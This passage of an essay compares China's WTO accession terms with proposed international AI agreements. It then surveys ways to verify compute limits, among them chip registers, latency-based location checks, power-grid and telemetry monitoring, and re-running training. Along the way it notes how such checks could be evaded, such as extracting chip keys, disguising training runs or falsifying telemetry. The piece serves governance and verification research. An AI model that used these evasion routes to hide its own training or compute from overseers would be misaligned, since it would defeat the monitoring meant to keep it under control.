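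Suppose protecting an industry is worth 10 to a government in an ordinary year and 50 in a crisis. If the penalty for using the clause is 5, the government will use the clause every year and the agreement will achieve little. If the penalty is 100, the government will never use the clause, and in a crisis it may abandon the agreement. If the penalty is 30, the government will use the clause only in a crisis and then go back to cooperating. Accepting the penalty also signals that it means to comply in future.

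The textile safeguard fits the prediction that an exit will be overused if it is easy to invoke. Once an importing country invoked it, China had to restrain its shipments immediately and got nothing in return. Producers soon filed requests over surges that hadn't happened yet. The safeguard's expiry date limited how long this could continue.

On paper, using Section 16 carried almost as little risk, since China had to wait at least two years to retaliate, but governments seldom used it. *More China Specific Safeguard Background* (Bown, 2009) counts 28 investigations opened by members worldwide by September 2009. By mid-2010, only the United States, Turkey and India had imposed limits.

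The theory can explain this if the penalty is only one of the drawbacks of using the safeguard. An American president also had to answer for higher prices at home and risked informal retaliation, such as China's duties on American chicken. The benefit was also small because other suppliers could replace the Chinese imports. Any one-country safeguard in an AI agreement would probably have the same weakness.

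Anti-dumping duties were an easier way than the safeguard to restrict Chinese imports. Rosendorff and Milner describe them as usually less burdensome to use than a traditional escape clause, and the protocol's nonmarket-economy method made them even easier to apply to China. Bown (2022) found that China's exports remained by far the main target of such trade remedies. So governments overused the easier remedy, as the theory predicts, but that remedy was anti-dumping law rather than the safeguard. The union's switch after 2012 is a small example of this.

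Rosendorff and Milner also argued that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude, and this may have been the special safeguard's main achievement. Congress created Section 421 in the same October 2000 law that allowed permanent normal trading terms for China. Then US Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky had told Congress that the safeguard covered all industries and required less proof of injury. Congress might have passed the law without the safeguard, but its promise of protection probably made it easier for some members to vote yes.

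## Did the unequal terms end on time, and did other entrants accept similar ones?

The special safeguard ended on 11 December 2013, the date in the protocol. Governments still disagree about what expired in 2016 under the anti-dumping clause, and several other China-only terms have no end date. The table sorts the main terms by how the drafters meant them to end. It uses the WTO's published text of the protocol and, for the textile clause, the working party's report.

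| How the term ends | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Textile safeguard (end of 2008); transitional review (final round by year ten); special safeguard (12 years) | Ended on schedule |
| On a date, in unclear words | Nonmarket-economy method, Section 15(a) and (d) (one subparagraph expires after 15 years) | Members dispute what ended in December 2016 |
| Never | Ban on most export duties (Section 11.3); outside benchmarks for measuring Chinese subsidies (Section 15(b)); duty to let markets set prices (Section 9); a broader test for acting against subsidies to state companies (Section 10.2) | Still in force |

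The drafters knew how to end a provision completely, as they did in Section 16.9, which terminated the whole safeguard after 12 years. In Section 15, they set an expiry date for a single subparagraph but not for the text around it.

### How the nonmarket-economy method works

Anti-dumping investigators in the importing country compare a product's export price with its normal value, usually its price in the exporter's home market. If the export price is lower and the imports injure a domestic industry, the country may add a duty no larger than the difference.

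The comparison means little if the exporter's government sets the home price. *China's NME status at the WTO* (Hošman, 2021) traces the rule for such cases to 1955, when Czechoslovakia, itself a planned economy, proposed a note to GATT's article on dumping. The note lets importers depart from a strict comparison when the exporting state has a complete or nearly complete monopoly of trade and fixes all domestic prices. By 2001, China no longer fitted that description well.

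Several importers had laws that went further than the note. While China was still negotiating, UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, argued that members wrote special terms into accessions because newcomers could otherwise have successfully challenged those laws. Section 15(a) gave the importers this protection. They had to use Chinese prices if the producers could "clearly show" that market conditions prevailed in their industry, but could use another method if the producers couldn't.

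In an invented example of how that method can change a duty, a Chinese factory sells a ladder for $50 at home and exports it for $48. Under the ordinary rule, the $2 gap allows a duty of up to about 4% of the export price.

Under the nonmarket-economy method, investigators take the factory's own inputs and price them in another country, called the surrogate. Suppose each ladder takes 8 kilograms of aluminium, three hours of work and some electricity:

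| | Priced in Thailand | Priced in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, 8 kg | $32 (at $4 a kg) | $40 (at $5 a kg) |
| Labour, 3 hours at $4 | $12 | $12 |
| Electricity | $4 | $4 |
| Overheads and profit, 25% | $12 | $14 |
| Normal value | $60 | $70 |
| Gap from the $48 export price | $12 | $22 |
| Highest duty | 25% | 46% |

The factory acts the same way in all three calculations, but its duty depends on whose prices the investigators use. A $1 difference in the surrogate's price of aluminium nearly doubles the duty.

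The US Commerce Department looks for surrogates among market economies with similar income levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Status as a Nonmarket Economy (NME)* (2019), Commerce's candidates in recent Chinese cases were Bulgaria, Ecuador, Romania, South Africa, Thailand and Mexico. Commerce also sets a single China-wide rate for all exporters that can't show they operate free of government control.

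The Congressional Research Service compares ten products on which the United States imposed duties against both China and at least one market economy between 2010 and 2016. The China-wide rates ran from 126% to 408%. In seven of the ten cases, every market-economy rate was below 100%. Hošman cites average US duties of 154% on Chinese goods and 49% on other countries' goods. The EU averages he cites are 61% and 31%. These gaps probably overstate the effect of surrogate prices, because a China-wide rate also penalises companies for failing to prove their independence, and Chinese exporters may have dumped more.

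Treating China as a nonmarket economy affected trade less than the dispute over it suggests. Hošman quotes a 2016 estimate by Bown that temporary trade barriers of all kinds covered about 7% of China's exports to the G20 countries, or roughly $100 billion. Bown thought the trade lost because of the nonmarket treatment was much closer to $10 billion, or even $1 billion.

### What expired after fifteen years

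Paragraph (d) of Section 15 gave China three ways out:

- If China established under an importing member's own law that it was a market economy, all of paragraph (a) would end for that member. The member's law had to contain the criteria by the date China joined.
- If China established under that law that one industry was market-based, the nonmarket terms would stop for that industry.
- "In any event", subparagraph (a)(ii) would expire 15 years after accession, on 11 December 2016.

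Subparagraph (a)(ii), the rule for producers who could not show market conditions, expired. Subparagraph (a)(i), on producers who could, did not expire, and neither did the opening sentence, which mentions a method not based on Chinese prices. *China's WTO Complaint Against U.S. NME Treatment* (2016), a post on a trade law blog, points out that the remaining text does not specify what an importer should do when producers cannot show market conditions.

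China argues that the method ended on that date. In its view, (a)(ii) was the only legal basis for rejecting Chinese prices, so the ordinary anti-dumping rules apply again. Supporters of this reading cite US Trade Representative Barshefsky, who told Congress in February 2000 that the deal let the United States keep its method for 15 years. They also cite the Appellate Body's remark, in a 2011 ruling on EU duties on Chinese fasteners, that the special rules in paragraph (a) would expire in 2016.

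The opposing reading is that only one subparagraph expired and the rest of Section 15 still has legal force. On this view, Barshefsky promised that the method would be free from legal challenge for 15 years, but did not say it would be illegal afterwards. *The U.S. View of Section 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* (2017) quotes a US legal paper which argues that the Appellate Body's remark was not a considered interpretation, because the fasteners appeal did not depend on paragraph (d). The same paper also treats Section 15 as merely confirming that GATT already lets importers reject prices not set by markets, in which case the expiry hardly matters.

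Some lawyers have argued that nothing changed in 2016. This is the hardest position to defend, because it leaves the 15-year date with no purpose. In the litigation, the United States and the EU took the milder position that Chinese producers had to prove that market conditions prevailed before December 2016, and that afterwards the importing government had to find evidence that they didn't. This reading gives the expiry some effect and keeps the rest of the section in force, but no sentence in the protocol shifts the burden of proof in this way. As Hošman notes, the remaining parts of paragraph (d) still describe China as the party that must establish its status.

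China's reading needs the fewest additions to the text. Critics object that it leaves the surviving parts of paragraph (a) with no effect, but those parts had effect for 15 years, and transitional rules often leave behind text that no longer applies. The weakness of China's reading is that the drafters could have ended the whole section, as they did with the safeguard, but chose narrower words.

### After the date passed

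On 12 December 2016, one day after the expiry, China filed WTO complaints against the United States (DS515) and the EU (DS516). It held consultations with the United States but never asked for a panel in that case.

The United States kept both the non-market-economy label and the method that went with it. In October 2017, the Commerce Department published a review of China's status under six factors in US law. These are the currency, wage bargaining, foreign investment, state ownership, government control over resources and prices, and any other factor Commerce considers appropriate. Wils-Owens (2017), in *China's Status as a Non-Market Economy*, concluded that the state's role caused "fundamental distortions" throughout the economy. Commerce opened the review during an investigation of Chinese aluminium foil, which led to duties of about 97% to 162%, according to Yicai Global's *China protests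 after US concludes it is a non-market economy*.

The EU rewrote its law instead. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Protection from dumped and subsidised imports* (2018) describes the proposal as a response to the expiry and to unfair trade practices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2321* (2017) ended the use of a list of nonmarket economies for WTO members and introduced a test of "significant distortions" that applies to any exporting country. The test works as follows:

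1. The European Commission may publish a report on distortions in a country or sector, such as state ownership, biased lending or weak bankruptcy law.
2. Companies in the EU can rely on that report when they ask for an investigation.
3. If the Commission finds significant distortions, it builds the normal value from undistorted costs, for instance those of a country at a similar level of development.
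4. Exporters can contest the evidence, and the Commission can use their own costs where they prove these are undistorted.

The new rules took effect on 20 December 2017, and a long report on distortions in China followed (European Commission, 2018). The Commission now has to make a case before it sets Chinese prices aside, but the result for an exporter can be much the same, as the Commission intended. In a declaration attached to the regulation, it said the purpose was to maintain "the continued protection of the Union industry". Existing duties kept the old method until their first expiry review, so for some products it continued for several years after the 2016 date.

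China pursued its case against the EU's old method. POLITICO's *China's Losing Fight at the WTO* (2019) describes the panel's confidential interim report of 27 March 2019, which would have let an importer set Chinese prices aside if it found, by its own "positive and objective determination", that market conditions did not prevail in the industry. This is close to the EU's reading, since it requires the importer to make the finding.

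On 7 May 2019 China asked the panel to stop. *China Pulls WTO Suit over Claim to Be a Market Economy* (Miles, 2019) cites a trade official who said China had lost so much of the case that it wanted to keep the reasoning private. WTO rules let a complainant suspend a case for up to 12 months, after which the panel loses its authority. The panel lapsed on 15 June 2020, according to *Dispute Settlement DS516* (2016), antidumping.vn's copy of the WTO's case summary, so members still have no ruling on what expired.

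A ruling for China might not have settled the matter either. US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer told the Senate in 2017 that such a ruling would be "cataclysmic" for the WTO.

Some terms also had relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit once a party meets them, whatever the date. These gave China little, because each importing country judged China under its own law and had industries that benefited from a refusal. More than 80 countries did recognise China as a market economy, including New Zealand in 2004 and Australia in 2005. But Australia still replaced Chinese costs with other figures in some cases, under a different WTO rule that covers a "particular market situation" in the exporting country. An AI agreement would probably run into the same difficulty if it let each party decide under its own law when another had earned looser compute limits.

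### The export-duty promise, which has no end

GATT does not forbid export duties, so a WTO member may tax its exports unless it has promised not to. China made such a promise, with no end date, in Section 11.3 of its accession protocol. It agreed to eliminate all taxes and charges on exports except those on the products in Annex 6 and customs fees that comply with Article VIII of GATT.

It also turned out to have fewer exceptions than an ordinary WTO obligation. Article XX of GATT allows measures that would otherwise break the treaty if, for example, they are needed to protect health or they conserve exhaustible resources. In 2009 the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged China's export duties and quotas on raw materials, including bauxite, coke, fluorspar and zinc. China defended some of the duties under Article XX, arguing that they conserved a scarce mineral or cut pollution from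 production.

The panel ruled in 2011 that China could not use Article XX for a breach of Section 11.3, and the Appellate Body agreed in January 2012. The ruling depended on small differences in wording:

| Section | Wording | Could China use Article XX? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, right to trade | Opens by preserving China's right to regulate trade consistently with the WTO Agreement | Yes, according to a 2009 ruling on books and films |
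| 11.1 and 11.2, customs fees and internal taxes | Must conform with "the GATT 1994" as a whole | The ruling contrasted this wording with 11.3 |
| 11.3, export duties | Refers only to Annex 6 and Article VIII | No |

China tried again after the United States, the EU and Japan challenged its limits on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum in 2012. Section 1.2 makes the protocol "an integral part" of the WTO Agreement, so China argued that Section 11.3 should count as part of GATT, the agreement closest to its subject, and be covered by GATT's exceptions. One of the three panellists agreed that China could use the exceptions, but the majority did not. China's appeal relied on Section 1.2 together with Article XII, the accession clause of the WTO's founding agreement, according to a USTR submission. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August 2014.

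China could still invoke Article XX for its quotas, because GATT itself forbids those. It lost on the facts because the quotas limited foreign buyers without matching limits on Chinese users. In both cases the panels also found that China would have lost on the duties even if Article XX had applied, because it had not met the article's requirements. Even so, a member without China's promise on export duties could tax exports of the same ore to protect miners' health or to raise money, while China may do neither unless the ore is on its list.

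The negotiators probably did not intend this, since nobody had an obvious reason to deny China a health exception for export duties while allowing one for import licences. More likely, they drafted the sections separately and did not check them against each other. The promise in Section 11.3 also covers only taxes and charges, so it does not apply to the export licences that China began requiring for seven rare earths in April 2025, on security grounds.

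Correcting a term of this kind is very hard. Qin distinguishes promises about market access from rules of conduct. After three years, a member can renegotiate a tariff ceiling if it offers compensation, but members can change a rule of conduct only through the WTO's amendment procedure, which they find almost impossible to complete. Most of China's special duties are rules of conduct, so a drafting slip made in 2001 is in practice permanent.

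### Poland, Romania and Hungary

Planned economies had accepted special terms before 2001. When Poland joined GATT in 1967, it had no customs tariff and the state controlled all foreign trade, so a promise to cut tariffs would have had no effect. At members' request, Poland instead agreed to raise the total value of its imports from them by at least 7% a year, a rate that doubles imports in just over ten years.

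The *Protocol for the Accession of Poland*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was more flexible than China's. Each year Poland and the other members would review the past twelve months' trade and consult on Poland's import target for the next year. A shortfall did not count against Poland if its own exports had fallen unexpectedly. From January 1971 Poland could change its import pledge even if the others objected, and they could then change commitments of equal value. The protocol's safeguard against Polish goods required serious injury, while China's required only material injury, and Poland could retaliate without a waiting period.

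The pledge came to serve a purpose its drafters probably did not intend. In late 1982 the United States withdrew most-favoured-nation treatment from Poland on the ground that the country had missed its import commitment. Poland called the move political. GAO's *International Trade*, a 1990 fact sheet, reports that the State Department itself attributed the decision to martial law in Poland. The United States restored the treatment in 1987. A numerical target makes a breach easy to prove, so it also gives a government a legal ground for a penalty it wants for other reasons.

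The existing members were slow to end their discriminatory quotas on Polish goods. The protocol let them keep the quotas as long as they gradually relaxed them, and it left the end date to the third yearly consultation. If members did not set a date then, they would reconsider the question every year until they did. In 1989 the European Community agreed to remove its remaining quotas by 1994, 27 years after Poland joined.

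Setting an end date did not by itself ensure that the unequal terms ended on time. GAO records that members promised to lift their quotas on Romanian goods within three years and those on Hungarian goods by the end of 1974. In 1990, some quotas on both countries' goods were still in place.

Romania, which joined in 1971, made a softer import pledge than Poland's. It promised its best efforts to raise imports from GATT members at least as fast as its five-year plan raised imports overall. Hungary persuaded members in 1973 that its tariffs governed its trade, so it negotiated tariff cuts and made no import pledge. Poland later wanted the same treatment. It introduced a tariff in January 1988, then asked to replace its 7% pledge with an ordinary schedule.

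### What negotiators kept after China

Vietnam joined the WTO in January 2007 and Russia in August 2012. Their terms show which of China's devices members asked for again.

| Entrant | Import pledge | Special review | Safeguard against its goods alone | Special anti-dumping terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1967 | 7% a year | Yearly | Yes | In the working party's report, no end date |
| Romania, 1971 | Best efforts | Every two years | Yes | As Poland |
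| Hungary, 1973 | None | Every two years | Yes | As Poland |
| China, 2001 | None | Yearly for eight years, then once more | For 12 years | One subparagraph expires after 15 years |
| Vietnam, 2007 | None | None | None | One subparagraph expires at the end of 2018 |
| Russia, 2012 | None | None | None | None |

Members dropped the transitional review and the special safeguard when Vietnam joined. The record doesn't show whether they thought these had failed or saw less need for them. Vietnam was a much smaller exporter than China, and importers could still use anti-dumping duties against either country.

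Vietnam's accession terms included the same nonmarket-economy clause as China's and repeated its unclear ending almost word for word, with a different date. As with China, the US Commerce Department kept treating Vietnam as a nonmarket economy after the date passed, and it again declined to change that status on 2 August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vietnam's Nonmarket Economy (NME) Status*. Vietnam's negotiators could not have learned from the dispute over China's date, which began ten years after they finished.

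Russia needed no such clause, because the United States and the EU had both recognised it as a market economy in 2002. In anti-dumping cases, the EU still replaced the energy costs in some Russian exporters' records on the ground that Russian energy was abnormally cheap. Agence Europe's *EU anti-dumping duties criticised in dispute with Russia* reports that a WTO panel faulted the EU for this because it had not shown that the records misstated the companies' costs. In November 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the US Commerce Department returned Russia to nonmarket status. No treaty clause prevented this, which suggests that market status under another country's law is a weak concession to bargain for.

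Members also kept asking entrants for WTO-plus obligations, as they had before China joined, usually through paragraphs in the working party's report. By Qin's count, 14 of the 15 other entrants up to early 2002 promised to join the Government Procurement Agreement or to open talks on joining.

Later entrants also made promises on export duties, and the drafting improved. Vietnam agreed to reduce its export duties on scrap metal. Russia's promises cover several hundred products and are in its goods schedule, which is part of GATT, so the exceptions in GATT's Article XX apply to them. Russia finished negotiating in late 2011, after the panel had ruled against China on raw materials and found that those exceptions did not cover China's export-duty promises.

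### The Phase One purchase targets

Quantity promises came back in January 2020, when the United States and China signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate, for a total of about $502 billion. The agreement set separate targets for manufactured goods, farm products, energy and services.

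Bown tracked the purchases month by month and found that China bought about 58% of the total it had committed to buy. This was less than it would have bought in two years at the 2017 rate, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. It came closest to its target on farm goods, at about 83%, and did worst on energy, at about 37%.

China's purchases were easy to count because both governments publish trade statistics. The targets were hard to meet, partly because of events that neither side controlled. The pandemic began within weeks of the signing and stopped most Chinese travel to the United States, which counts as a purchase of services. Boeing could not deliver its 737 MAX to Chinese airlines. The targets were also implausible from the start, because they required China's purchases to grow far faster than they ever had. Poland's protocol had excused shortfalls that followed a fall in its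 exports and let Poland revise its pledge, whereas Phase One offered only consultations if an unforeseen event caused delay.

The targets were also hard to reconcile with China's accession terms. In Section 6 of the protocol, China promised not to direct its state trading companies on the quantity, value or country of origin of what they buy, except as WTO rules allow. Having to deliver a fixed value of purchases from one country gave the government a strong reason to direct them, even though the United States had spent two decades asking China to leave such choices to the market.

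The agreement had no neutral panel to rule on disputes. After consultations, the complaining side could impose its own penalty, and if the other side thought the penalty unjustified, it could only withdraw from the agreement. Washington did not penalise China when the purchase period ended. Almost four years later, in October 2025, it opened an investigation into China's compliance.

A cap on training compute differs from a purchase target because a government can order companies in its territory to stay below the cap, whereas purchases also depend on prices, demand and what the seller can deliver. Targets that require a result, such as using a set share of national compute for safety research, would be closer to the Phase One targets, because a government could miss them without deciding to break its commitment.

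## Can AI commitments be checked as reliably as trade commitments?

China's tariff promises were easy to check because any importer could compare the published rate with the ceiling in the schedule. An importer charged more than the ceiling had a customs receipt to prove it, money to recover, and a foreign supplier whose government might take up the complaint.

An importer who is charged more than the agreed tariff has a receipt to prove it. If a company trains a model with more compute than an agreement allows, it overcharges no one, and the people abroad who bear the risk have no similar record. Those who might notice are mostly the company's engineers, the cloud company that rents it chips, and the utility that sells it electricity.

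Cloud companies come closest to the importer's position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, so a regulator could ask for those records. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, and a government or company that owns its chips has no provider. Engineers know more, but while an importer complains to get money back, an engineer who reports a secret state project may lose a job or go to prison.

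Existing rules therefore rely on what developers report about themselves. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to confirm those figures. WTO members reading China's subsidy notifications had a similar problem, but researchers could look up many of the Chinese documents behind a subsidy.

### Two separate tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier has to confirm both that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. In practice, this means finding all the chips and confirming that the declared ones are used as their owners declared. Customs services face similar problems with smuggled and falsely labelled goods. Both checks are necessary because a state could describe every run in its declared data centres honestly and train a forbidden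 model somewhere else.

### Keeping a register of chips

New chips are the easier part of the search. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers use for AI.) A register could assign each chip an ID at the factory and track it to a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium.

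Chips that have already left the factory are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

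A million missing chips would be a serious gap. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. If the missing chips were comparable to H100s, they could complete about 50 such runs at once.

A location check can show that a registered chip is still where it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

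The location check depends on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### What export controls show about inspections

The United States already has to find out where advanced chips go, because it restricts their export to China and some other countries. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assessed ten methods that the US export-control agency (BIS), exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. Their ratings include the following:

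- On-site inspections are highly effective, but they are intrusive and take a lot of staff time.
- Location checks based on reply times are also highly effective and hardly intrusive, but they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.
- Video inspections are moderately effective, because someone can stage or fake the pictures.
- Checks of export documents have low effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide ownership behind other companies.

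Another proposal is to ask buyers at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. A buyer who has secretly resold those chips can't return them.

A 2026 criminal case shows how an inspection can fail. US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the group had already shipped the real servers and set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

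The episode resembles the US customs visits to foreign textile factories in 2005, which raised many suspicions of illegal rerouting but produced little evidence. Visits work best when inspectors know what should be in the building, so an inspection regime needs a good register first. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors to do some of the work, but no such system exists yet.

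### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all of those below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

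The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Parshall is more optimistic about small sites because the analysis uses electricity data instead of images. It starts with a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses close at night, so their average use is only about half of their peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically averaged above 90% of their peak. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out.

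A cluster that shared a meter with a factory would not, and inspectors would have to go and look. Parshall estimates that a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 clusters of this size, and that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide one. The number of visits follows from these figures:

1. A randomly chosen visit has a chance of about 1 in 1,800 of finding a cluster (130 divided by 235,000).
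2. To have a 95% chance of at least one find, inspectors need about 5,400 visits.
3. Over the two years that Parshall allows for discovery, that is about 2,700 visits a year.

The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so this number is manageable. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same method requires about 24,000 visits a year.

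These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips, and they leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. They also assume that nobody has falsified the meter readings, although under an agreement between rivals, the state under suspicion would usually own or regulate the grid.

Parshall's best precedent comes from British Columbia, where the power company BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to locate illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro cut the annual theft by more than 80%. But the theft was costing it money, so it had the same motive as the overcharged importer. A utility would have no such reason to investigate a secret training site that paid its electricity bill.

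### Confirming what declared chips are doing

A visitor to a data centre sees the same racks and fans whatever the chips are computing. For many proposed rules, the most important distinction is between training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). Both can use the same chips, so researchers have looked for physical differences between the two activities. Most of the experiments date from 2026.

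Training on many chips proceeds in steps of about a second each. The chips first compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, so the whole site's electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that takes two readings a second.

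A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% false-alarm rate an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Judging a day's readings together lowers the rate to 0.1% for a whole run. In the paper's small-scale training tests, hiding a run from this method took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. But the power readings all came from a mathematical model, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also cause alarms.

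Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used real hardware, though only one chip. They clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 unrelated jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

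*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and memory use that Nvidia chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari sampled these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. This method needs no probe, but the operator's own software reads the counters, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that protected hardware would have to stop operators from falsifying them. An outside probe avoids that problem but requires the inspecting side to install and guard equipment next to the chips.

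In all three studies, accuracy fell when the researchers disguised the training. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, adding examples of known disguises to the classifier's training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. A state with a large budget could still invent a disguise that no verifier had anticipated.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid this race by having the verifier record a chip's supply current during its owner's declared work, then raise an alarm whenever later readings differ from the recording. In a test on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

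This is the closest of these methods to a tariff check, because it compares what a party does with what the party has declared. The weak point is the first recording. If it leaves out some honest work, the monitor may constantly raise false alarms, and if the operator tampers with it, the monitor may miss hidden training. The test model had only 168 million parameters, so the result still needs confirmation on large systems.

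### Network records and re-running

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data, for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Anyone who later receives the data can recompute the code, but nobody can practically recover the data from the code. The operator keeps the data and gives the inspector the codes. The inspector later picks some codes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

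Nobody has yet tested the proposed design in a data centre. By the proposal's estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not directly detect the training.

Re-running parts of a model's training is the most direct check. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. The verifier picks a random stretch between two consecutive copies, repeats the training steps from the first and compares the result with the second. Falsifying the record is risky because the developer doesn't know which stretch the verifier will pick.

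The verifier can then add up the confirmed work and compare it with everything the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Parshall assumes that an H100 performs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice. At that speed, 10,000 chips can perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the verifier can account for 95% of that, about 10^24 FLOP a month is left unaccounted for, and a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than eight years. With 100,000 chips and the same 5% gap, it would take ten months, so larger data centres need more precise accounting.

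Re-running has to happen somewhere that neither side can spy on or manipulate. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The developer would also have to supply its code, data and model. A trader can compare a tariff with a schedule without learning anything secret, which may be the biggest practical difference between checking trade and checking AI.

### How ready are the methods?

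In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They were much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons.

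Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider the methods that rely on people the most ready to use, and expect that determined states could get round the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

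Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table compares some of those ratings with other judgements.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Scher and Thiergart agree; Avellar and Grunewald warn of the cost in staff |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them |
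| Location checks | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant versions | Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could start within about a year |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Baker and colleagues see unsolved technical problems |
| Workload classification | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult against a hostile state |
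| Re-running training | Research needed | Baker and colleagues say it probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Meters built into chips | Research needed | Baker and colleagues see severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers |

Some of these judgements are already becoming outdated. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring wrongly detects training. Kimpson and colleagues published such a measurement in October, although only for simulated sites.

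The sources disagree about how long verification would take to set up. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Harack and colleagues estimate a shorter period, partly because their scheme adds equipment to data centres, so states would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. Ansari also warns that chip production may spread to more countries in the meantime, which would weaken any register.

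They also disagree about which task is hardest. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips will fail first, because the compute needed for a dangerous model is shrinking. They think declared sites are manageable because inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to chips they can't verify. This probably understates the difficulty, since few states would sign an agreement that might shut down a compliant data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political obstacles out of their analysis.

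Parshall's method can detect a hidden site with 16 chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten's misses sites much smaller than 10,000 chips. Most of this gap comes from access. Parshall's method relies on electricity meters, which a state can read only with its rival's cooperation, while Koopmanschap and Barten's uses satellites, which need no permission.

### Why a test score is weaker evidence than a count

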